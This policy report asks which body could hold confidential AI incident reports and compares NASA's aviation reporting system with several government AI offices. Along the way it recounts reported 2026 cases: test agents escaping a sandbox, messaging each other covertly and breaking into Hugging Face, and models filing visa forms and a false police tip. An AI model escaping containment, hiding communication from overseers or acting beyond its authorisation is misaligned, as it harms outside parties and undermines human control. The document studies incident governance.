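# Who Should Hold Confidential AI Incident Reports? Candidate Stewards and Their Independence

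## What would a steward of near-miss reports do, and how is its independence judged?

An AI incident steward would receive confidential reports of failures and near misses from the companies that build AI systems, protect whoever files them, work out what went wrong and send the lessons to others who could suffer the same failure. No body of any size does this for AI. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely. Candidates for the job include government AI institutes, industry associations, a federally funded research centre, standards bodies, insurers, universities and a new charity. A break-in in July 2026 illustrates the kind of knowledge such a body would handle.

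### Who knew what in July 2026

Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. In mid-July its staff found an intruder in part of its production systems and shut it out. The company first disclosed this publicly on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It attributed the whole campaign to AI agents, which are software that uses a language model to act on its own, but said it did not know which model they used.

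On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two of its models could hack, and they had escaped from the test environment. OpenAI had found this out the day before. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, it had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool inside OpenAI raised an alert that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI recounted in its August technical report that the two companies had been investigating the same event separately. Tom's Hardware,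 in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relayed a Wall Street Journal estimate that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and the confirmation to Hugging Face.

Earlier signs had appeared in late May, when an internal team at OpenAI saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests the next day. The incident response leaders had not understood what the message board meant, and outsiders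 learned of it only in August.

Outsiders can sometimes detect what an AI agent did without knowing whose agent it was. The research lab Transluce found that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but it could not confidently link the attempts to OpenAI, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The developer holds the records that would settle such a question: the transcripts of what each agent did, the alerts, and the notes of who decided to carry on. Outsiders would struggle to match the scale of these records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of roughly 481 million transcripts of its Claude models. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed for unauthorised access to real systems. The search confirmed four incidents and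 found no others as serious. An earlier, narrower scan had missed one of the four, which dated from January and came to light in August.

That last case also shows that a steward cannot collect reports of events that nobody has noticed. But OpenAI's staff had noticed the signs from May and June, which are the kind of material a steward exists to collect.

### Near misses and control incidents

In October 2026, three US agencies gave these events an official name, "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for the most advanced AI. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines such an incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed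 actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task or the measures that keep them under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so an agent that obeys a hacker's planted instructions falls outside the definition. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and the incident need not harm an outside party.

An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not complete its task offline tried to break through to the internet and failed, which fits this definition. The successful escapes later that month look like full control incidents, whether or not they hurt anyone.

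Safety researchers usually distinguish near misses from incidents differently than the agencies do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. By that definition, a harmless escape from a test environment is a near miss, while the agencies would count it as an incident. A steward would want reports of near misses under either definition, because both kinds give warning while doing little harm.

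Most reporting laws are triggered by harm, so they leave out near misses. The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to a death, serious damage or a comparable result. California's SB 53 is mostly similar but also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* noted that Californian officials judged even the Hugging Face break-in to fall below the state's threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the European duty applies to models on the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never released.

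### How many incidents there are

Published counts for 2026 run from dozens to tens of thousands, because the counters look in different places.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own evaluations and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, so the list reflects how openly companies report incidents at least as much as how often their agents misbehave. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

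In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. With other documented cases added, his total exceeds 80, but he does not explain how he got that number.

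Ordinary users see different problems. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the UK AI Security Institute, collects complaints people post on X. It logged more than 1,600 in 2026, over 300 of them in July, according to Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, a Croatian article that relays the Guardian's reporting. Most came from programmers, and the observatory misses problems that people keep to themselves.

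The largest figure comes from inside the companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not yet public. The figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. Even if only one in a hundred deserved an outsider's attention, that would mean hundreds of reports, several times as many as METR has been able to list.

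### The steward's work, step by step

Suppose that OpenAI had filed a report in the last days of May. The steward's first task is intake, which requires deciding who may file. If only the company may, the archive will contain what its managers know. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the message board were not in charge of incident response, so a channel open to individual engineers would have been more likely to produce a report about it. Wei and Heim argue more generally for taking reports from several kinds of people, since each knows a different part of the story. The steward also needs a threshold for reports, or tens of thousands of trivial episodes will bury the few that matter. The three US agencies list severity scores as future work and ask each firm to score severity itself, so a steward would have to write its own scale at first.

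Next, an analyst asks the reporter which safeguard failed, and whether someone decided to let the test run on and why. METR's experience suggests that much depends on this step, since public accounts of incidents often contain so little detail that METR found them hard to grade. The analyst can follow up only if the steward knows who filed the report, so the report must be confidential rather than anonymous. For a time, the steward therefore holds the file with names attached, which is its most dangerous version.

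De-identification removes those names, and it is harder in AI than in industries with thousands of operators because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a steward removed OpenAI's name from the May report but left in the benchmark, the server software and the date, a competitor's engineer could probably still identify the company. Third parties can also reveal the names. When Anthropic published a set of incidents on 9 October without naming the organisations involved, the Philadelphia police had already put out a press release about their own case that morning. A steward would therefore have to blur technical details too, which would make the lesson less useful to the engineers who need it.

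A steward can learn more by analysing many reports together than by reading one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that a body of reports could reveal which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. The summer of 2026 offers an example. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that their testers believed was sealed. Anthropic's four incidents began with a configuration error that left models on the open internet while their instructions described an offline simulation. The causes differed, but both firms relied on isolation that failed. An analyst with both firms' reports could have seen this before either company published anything.

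A steward would sometimes need to send an alert before several reports revealed a pattern. In early June, it could have warned other developers that agents can use a shared software server to pass messages and reach the internet, and advised them to check their own servers, without naming OpenAI. A steward could also send alerts from victims to developers. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server, which OpenAI would recognise but most people would not. If a steward had circulated such traces to the handful of companies able to recognise them, investigators at the two companies might have connected their findings sooner.

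The steward's last product is a public summary that gives totals, types of failure, how long firms took to detect them, and whether firms carried out the fixes. Wei and Heim distinguish four things a recipient may do with reports: share the information with others in the field, disclose it to the public, audit the company, or take regulatory action. A steward, as defined here, does the first two. Other bodies handle audits, punishment, and the full investigation of grave accidents. GovAI wants independent experts to carry out those investigations.

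### Why firms hold back, and why the public may object

A developer that has a near miss gains little by reporting it, and rivals would learn about its unreleased systems. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI revealed an internal research model that it had never meant to release, and mentioned a second one from the same family as its next product.

Officials may respond to a voluntary report with penalties or harsh words, which could discourage other companies from reporting. On 9 October, Anthropic voluntarily told the White House about several past incidents. In one, a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. In a statement that day, the White House referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions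 on US govt websites*.

The most concrete danger is legal. After the break-in, 15 US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general served a subpoena. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what safety analysts want, but also what plaintiffs and prosecutors want. Firms may therefore write less down or be careful about what they publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's 37-page report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own post-mortem contained far more technical evidence.

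Disclosure also brings bad press, which investors read. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, within weeks of its disclosures. A company in that position has to consider how each admission affects its valuation.

The companies still published a good deal in 2026, often about events that a victim, a government tester or an outside researcher already knew of or was likely to find. Near misses with no outside witness are the most likely to remain undisclosed.

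The public has its own reasons to be wary of a confidential archive, though the evidence for this comes from recent events, not polling. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it to. Both reasons are respectable, but without the names citizens cannot check the company's judgement that the effects were minimal. Delays give further reason for wariness. On 18 July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police, who heard in early October, complained about the wait. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach there, by TechRadar's count. Anyone who has followed these cases could suspect that a sealed archive would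 be used to hide bad news. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, instead wants firms to be legally required to publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

The steward could answer part of this objection by refusing any report of harm to someone outside the firm until the firm has told that person. A promise to protect the reporter need not include hiding the harm from that person.

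### Five tests of independence

A steward has to be independent of several parties, and a general assurance of independence is of little use. Each of the five tests below therefore includes a question that a reader could answer from a charter, budget or statute.

| Test | Question to ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust from rival firms | Who can read a report before the names come out? | Staff on loan from a competitor |
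| Trust from the public | Who can stop or edit the public summary? | The firms that filed the reports |
| Source of funding | How much of next year's budget could one payer withdraw? | Most of it |
| Exposure to capture | Who can dismiss the director? | A board of company executives, or a minister acting alone |
| Distance from enforcement | Who can demand the file? | Any agency that can fine the reporter |

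Capture means that a body comes to serve those it depends on rather than its stated purpose. People usually associate it with industry, but a government can also capture a steward, for instance by pressing it to play down failures at a company the government favours or play up failures at one it dislikes.

The tests conflict most over enforcement. A firm would like its file kept out of prosecutors' reach, which can look like impunity to the public. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems which try to serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice because the two goals call for opposite designs, since people who fear a fine do not volunteer reports. They suggest a separate system for each goal, such as aviation's voluntary channels alongside another route that can lead to an audit. For the May signals, that would mean protecting OpenAI's report to the steward, so Alabama would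 lose a convenient summary but could still subpoena the company's own logs and messages as evidence.

Funding creates a similar conflict. Developers are more likely to take part if they pay for the steward, but the public will wonder what influence they have bought. Government funding may reassure the public, but firms will remember the White House's statement of 9 October and ask how long the government will go without looking at the reports. The public summary also makes it hard to satisfy both groups, because the details that would convince a sceptical reader often reveal who filed the report.

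A few arrangements should suit everyone, including a fixed publication date and a director with a fixed term whom neither the companies nor the administration in office can remove at will.

The first test can mislead. Firms may trust a steward because it keeps its promises or because they control it, and the two look the same from outside for years. Their trust therefore counts in a steward's favour only if the answers about budget and dismissal show that they don't control it.

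## Why did aviation give its incident reports to NASA instead of its regulator?

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others in the United States have sent confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA gave the work to NASA because pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

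### The close call before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 miles out, and gave them no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only on a later part of the route. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport. All 85 passengers and seven crew members died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

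The NTSB, the federal board that investigates air accidents, found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. They had missed the mountain, landed, looked at the chart again and realised how low they had been. The crew reported the mistake to an internal programme that their airline had started that January, with a promise not to punish pilots or identify them to outsiders. The airline contacted the Dulles tower and believed afterwards that controllers would in future give this clearance only about 30 miles out. It also showed the approach to several other pilots, who all read the chart correctly, and decided it had nothing to recommend to the FAA. It then sent its own crews a notice that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but crews at other airlines did not get the notice.

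The NTSB found that the FAA had been warned about the problem, though people often tell this as a story of information that never left one company. The airline had spoken to FAA staff at the tower, and both the US Air Force and TWA itself had warned the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act on a problem it had known about for several years as a contributing factor in the crash. Linda Connell, a later director of ASRS, told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that United Airlines had reported its crews' confusion and that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". A reporting system could have passed United's warning to TWA's pilots, but it could not have made the FAA fix its terminology.

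Witnesses told the NTSB that the FAA heard so little from individuals because it had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report unsafe procedures around airports, and because people feared punishment if they spoke up. The witnesses asked for a system that gave immunity to people who reported.

### The regulator tries first

The FAA started its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program on 1 May 1975. It promised immunity from discipline to pilots and controllers who reported promptly, except in cases of reckless operation, crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident, according to the FAA chronology quoted in a blog post, Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008). The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, was sceptical and wanted a third party to process the reports and keep them confidential, according to another extract in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson*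 (2007).

The promise of immunity did not win pilots over. William Reynard, who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that misgivings about the FAA's role soon became obvious. Connell went further, saying that the programme had received no reports after six months. By then the FAA had already signed an agreement that handed the reports to NASA. It did so on 15 August 1975, three and a half months after the launch.

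Pilots wanted distance from the people who could punish them. NASA was acceptable even though it is also a federal agency, because it had no power to regulate or discipline anyone. It also had its own reason to look after the system, since its researchers studied human error and wanted the data. Connell told AOPA that the rules also helped build trust by naming NASA as the recipient, when they could have referred to any third party outside the FAA. The FAA therefore could not move the reports to a more compliant organization without publicly changing the rules.

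NASA's researchers designed the new system around four principles: it would be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. It opened on 15 April 1976.

### What happens to a report

A reporter fills in a form on paper or online. The top section, called the identity strip, contains the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually tell whether an account makes sense.

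NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name included in both cases. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and sends an alert to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport or a chart office.

The analysts then group reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in full. NASA keeps a record of every report's broad category, but it codes only the chosen ones in detail and adds only those to the public database. An analyst may call the reporter with questions. Reynard explained that analysts may not contact anyone else to check the story, and that they delete the names of people, companies and aircraft.

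NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and returns it to the reporter, who can use it to prove that the report was on time. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and destroys the original report once the analysis is complete, so it then has no record of the reporter's name to give to a court or a journalist.

NASA hired a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, to process most of the reports. Battelle's staff worked next door to NASA's Ames Research Center in California. An advisory committee drawn from across aviation reviews policy changes before they take effect. The FAA has a seat on the committee but does not see the raw reports.

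### What the reporter gets in return

Reynard distinguished two promises that people tend to confuse. Under "use immunity", the FAA will not use a report against the person who filed it. Under "transactional immunity", the FAA will not penalise that person for the event itself.

Since 1979, a federal regulation has barred the FAA from using a report to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except where the information concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports. It can still act on a reported violation if it learns of the violation from another source, such as a controller who saw the aircraft in the wrong place.

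The promise about penalties is narrower. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an action that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
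- The FAA has not found the person in violation in any enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

A pilot can count on the waiver only about once in five years, because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. The waiver is also a policy without the force of law, and the FAA has narrowed it before. In July 1979, after a dispute over whether the waiver should exist at all, the agency replaced the original version with stricter terms that the industry's advisory group accepted. Reynard believed the broader waiver would eventually have ended the whole programme. He thought a reporting system could conceivably start without a waiver of penalties, but never without the bar on use. This matters for AI because no single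 agency could waive every penalty a developer might face.

### Fifty years of reports

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has passed 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Alerts have not grown at the same pace. Billings, one of the founders, recorded 130 alert bulletins in the system's first quarter, about one for every 11 reports.

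| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |
| April 1976 to April 2026 | over 2.3 million | over 8,150 | about 280 |

An AI steward would probably look more like ASRS in 1976, with a few reports that each deserve close reading. Even then, only 70 of the 130 alerts in that first quarter led to some action, though 108 drew a reply. NASA cannot order repairs, but its alerts do lead to small changes. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X on closed pavement so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway.

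The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management, and NASA made the same claim in *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), when it had processed about 338,000 reports. These assurances come from the two agencies that a breach would damage most. But a pilot who lost a licence because of a leaked report would have good reason to say so, and the pilots' union would have protested publicly.

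NASA acknowledged in its paper *ASRS* that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, although people sometimes treat them as one. The waiver probably adds another bias, since a pilot has most reason to file when somebody else may have noticed the mistake. Trends in the totals can also mislead. According to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*, NASA called 2023 a "banner year", with reports up by half since 2020, but the pandemic had sharply reduced flying in 2020. NASA's yearly figures show 107,879 reports in 2019 and 106,087 in 2023, so reporting had only returned to roughly its earlier level.

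ASRS also does badly on the funding test. The FAA pays for collecting and analysing the reports, while NASA contributes in-kind support, so the regulator could withhold the system's funding without breaking any promise of confidentiality. The FAA has kept paying for fifty years. One likely reason is that airlines, unions and pilots' associations use ASRS and would protest if it closed. A new AI steward would have no established users to defend it in its first years, when a hostile funder could do the most damage.

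### Eight developers and several hundred thousand pilots

The United States has several hundred thousand pilots, so if NASA publishes an account by an airline pilot who misread a chart one February, thousands of people could have written it. An AI steward would have far fewer potential reporters, which would make each one easier to identify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists notable frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, from eight developers: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI.

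In a hypothetical report from March 2025, the same month as that list, an AI agent under test found a password and used it to leave its test environment. The steward removes the company's name and then considers which other details to keep.

| Detail added to the published account | Developers that still fit |
|---|---|
| The reporter develops frontier models | 8 |
| It is an American company | 5 (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) |
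| The public cannot download the model | 4 (Meta drops out) |
| The company's cloud provider, which is also an investor, noticed the traffic | 2 (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| The company had announced the model but not yet put it on general release | 1 (OpenAI, whose o3 model fits) |

None of these details is a name, and each would look harmless to someone who did not know the industry. Some are also worth publishing. Other developers would like to know that a cloud provider caught the escape, so they can learn which alarm worked.

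If each detail in a report rules out half the candidates, three details are enough to identify one developer out of eight, while identifying one pilot out of 500,000 would take about 19. A rival developer needs fewer details than a journalist because it knows whether it filed the report itself. If only Anthropic and OpenAI fit the details, whichever of them didn't file the report knows that the other did.

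Aviation had a version of this problem in its founding case. The NTSB did not name the airline behind the October close call, but it gave the airport, the runway and the month the airline's reporting programme began. Anyone who knew that United had started such a programme that January could have identified the airline. By Connell's account, United had come forward itself, so the clues did no harm.

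A steward could wait until three or more developers had reported the same kind of failure and then publish a single account. That would work for common failures, but a rare and serious one might go unpublished for years. The steward could also widen the pool of reporters to include smaller developers, outside testers and businesses that use AI agents. This would help when the failure could have happened to any of them, but much less when it involved an unreleased model or thousands of agents at once, because few organisations have either.

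With so few AI developers, a steward could not honestly promise reporters that rivals would never guess who they were. It could promise not to give reports to regulators or courts, if the law allowed that, and to bar companies by contract from passing on the detailed version. ASRS relies on both anonymity and rules about how reports are used, but an AI steward would have to rely much more on the rules.

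### When the reporter is a company

ASRS mainly protects individuals who could lose a licence. Companies that confess to breaking aviation rules usually do so to the regulator. Under the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016), for instance, aircraft manufacturers disclose their own apparent violations to the FAA. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warned businesses that, under a similar programme, the agency need not accept a company's self-disclosure and may shut the company down if it doubts its qualifications. ASRS therefore provides fifty years of evidence that individuals will confess to a neutral body, but very little evidence about whether companies will. The non-profit MITRE's programme for airline data is a closer precedent for companies.

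The terms of the waiver would also suit an AI company poorly. OpenAI's on-call staff deliberately let the cyber test run on after the June alert, but nobody intended what followed. Rotor & Wing International called it "daunting" even for pilots to judge whether a mistake counts as inadvertent, and a company's decisions involve many more people. The five-year condition would be just as awkward because a developer that runs thousands of agents could use up its one waiver in a week.

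The exception for crimes could matter most. Breaking into someone else's computers can be a crime, although it is unsettled who would be guilty when an AI agent does it without instructions. A steward that copied NASA's rules might have to send prosecutors a report of the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's name on it. A report in May about agents passing messages on OpenAI's own server would have been more likely to stay confidential.

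The aviation model suits individual engineers better. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of aviation workers. Many airlines also have internal programmes, under agreements with the FAA and the pilots' union, and most of these support sharing reports with ASRS. Staff at an AI company could likewise report internally, and the company could forward copies to the steward. However, NASA's paper warned that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, which is another reason to let engineers report directly to the steward.

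Even then, an engineer would have little anonymity. Only a small team may know about a given near miss, and the team's manager could guess who reported it. Pilots have a similar problem because a cockpit holds only a few people, but their union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. Few AI engineers have a union, so someone else would have to demand those terms for them.

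## Could a government AI institute hold the reports without acting for the enforcers?

NASA could take pilots' reports because it had no power over their licences. Governments now run several offices that receive reports about AI failures, or easily could, and some are much closer to enforcement than NASA was. The British institute can only give advice, while the European one can fine the companies that report to it. In October 2026 the United States opened a voluntary channel for reporting near misses. The White House's response to a disclosure Anthropic made that month gave companies a first indication of how they might suffer for being candid.

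### Five offices, from adviser to enforcer

| Body | Parent and legal basis | Money and staff | What it may do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; no statute of its own | About £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Study it and advise ministers and developers |
| CAISSI | NIST, in the US Commerce Department; NIST's general powers | Up to $10 million from Congress to set it up in 2024; a few dozen staff in its early years | Study it and write voluntary guidance |
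| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | National Security Agency, in the Defense Department | Classified | Use it for cyber defence; the NSA must refer some possible crimes to prosecutors |
| California Office of Emergency Services | The state governor; SB 53 | Part of an agency that spends billions, mostly on disasters | Pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies |
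| EU AI Office | European Commission; the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Demand more information; the Commission can restrict a model or fine its provider |

UK AISI is the most independent of enforcers. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and no UK law obliges a company to send it anything. It could therefore promise confidentiality without breaking a duty to punish. It isn't completely separate from enforcement, since in 2025 it set up a team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal uses of AI. But that team focuses on people who misuse models, and would have had little use for a report about the agents' message board at OpenAI.

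CAISI has no regulatory powers either, but its parent, the Commerce Department, controls exports and used that power against an AI model in June 2026. CAISI has also worked with defence and intelligence officials for most of its existence. In November 2024, under its original name, it chaired a group on national security testing whose members included the Defense Department, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, according to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*.

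The NSA does both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity (NSA, 2026). Its centre works on cybersecurity and cannot fine anyone. But Executive Order 12333, which governs the US intelligence agencies, requires their heads to report possible violations of certain federal criminal laws to the attorney general. It is unsettled whether a break-in by an AI agent acting without instructions would count, and a developer's lawyer would want to know before sending the report. If an AI agent escapes through an unknown software flaw, a full report would also reveal that flaw to an agency that breaks into foreign systems. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use, so the NSA might not tell the software's maker.

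California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. Under SB 53, developers of frontier models must tell it about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office does not impose fines, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, such as failing to report, making a false statement or departing from its published safety framework. The incident itself is not a violation, but a candid report of one may give the attorney general a case by showing that the company ignored its framework. From 2027 the office must also give the governor and the legislature a yearly anonymised summary, though it may have little to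 summarise because the legal threshold is so high.

The EU AI Office is closest to enforcement because the Commission both receives the reports and imposes the fines. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the office without undue delay. A code of practice that most leading developers signed sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for other harms. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company has little reason to tell such an office more than the rules require. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but Hugging Face had already made it public by then.

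Some researchers want the recipient to have more power. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to argue before release that its system does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response, obtain whatever information it needed to investigate, and demand security improvements from all relevant developers.

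This threshold would catch many near misses, since an event can weaken a safety claim without hurting anyone. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment was sealed, the escapes in late May would have qualified. The proposal also suits emergencies in which hours matter, whereas a purely advisory body would have to ask for cooperation. But it is a poor way to collect doubtful cases, because the company first decides whether an event weakens a claim, and reporting it would invite an investigation. OpenAI's on-call staff judged that the June alert did not justify stopping the test, and a 24-hour deadline would not have changed their view that nothing serious had happened.

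### The channel that opened in October

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. The last three are about reporting.

Under Practice 8, a developer should notify anyone whose systems its agent compromised or exploited, including third parties whose systems the agent only passed through on the way to its target, as the National Law Review explained. The developer should also give their responders timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with the firms that supplied models, tests or infrastructure. This would have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face in July, when they spent several days investigating the same event separately.

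The co-founder of a security firm complained in TechRadar that the agencies had written for developers and left out victims. None of the organisations he counted as victims was training or testing an advanced agent when one reached it, so none was part of the document's intended audience. His firm works in this field and could benefit from the complaint, but he is right that a hospital or a government website would learn little from the practices about how to respond when a developer calls. That call can also come late. In his example, Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had committed in May.

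Practice 9 covers reporting to the government, in two stages. The company first meets its legal duties, including any cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. It may then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA's centre AI-specific information about near misses as well as control incidents. Like an analyst looking for lessons, the agencies want these voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which system it broke into.

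Because of the order of the two stages, police or prosecutors may learn the facts of a serious incident before CAISSI does. A promise of confidentiality from CAISSI would then add little. A near miss inside a company's own systems usually triggers no legal duty to report it, so CAISSI and the NSA would be the first officials to hear of it, and whether anyone else did would depend on how they handled the report.

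According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, under Practice 10, developers should tell the public what happened "where appropriate" and as early as feasible. That wording lets the company decide whether to tell the public, so it could follow all three practices after a near miss by writing to two agencies and publishing nothing.

The agencies promised reporters very little. The National Law Review notes that the document does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications with lawyers out of court, and advises companies to run their investigations under a lawyer's direction where they can. It also expects the practices to be used to judge whether a developer behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Companies could then find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" report,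 yet have no protection for what they put in it. Every duty in the National Law Review's list of reporting practices falls on the company, whereas NASA tells pilots what it will do with their reports.

The October channel mixes two activities that speakers at a workshop in May had separated. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the event, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. The channel is voluntary, like sharing, but information travels in one direction, as in reporting.

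NIST may yet provide a way to return lessons to the organisations that report incidents. It plans a "community of interest" where organisations would share what they learn from incidents, and a study of what AI companies need from information sharing and reporting, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. More than 400 people attended the May workshop, so there is an audience for the lessons. But a community that large could receive only the public version of a near-miss report.

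### Anthropic's visa forms and police tip

On Thursday 8 October, a week before the agencies published their practices, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 applications through the department's public visa website, one in May and 19 in August. This was the government's first big test of how to receive such a report. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 gave these numbers in *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, which relays reporting by Axios. All 20 applications were incomplete, so the department did not process them, and it said that nobody had compromised its systems.

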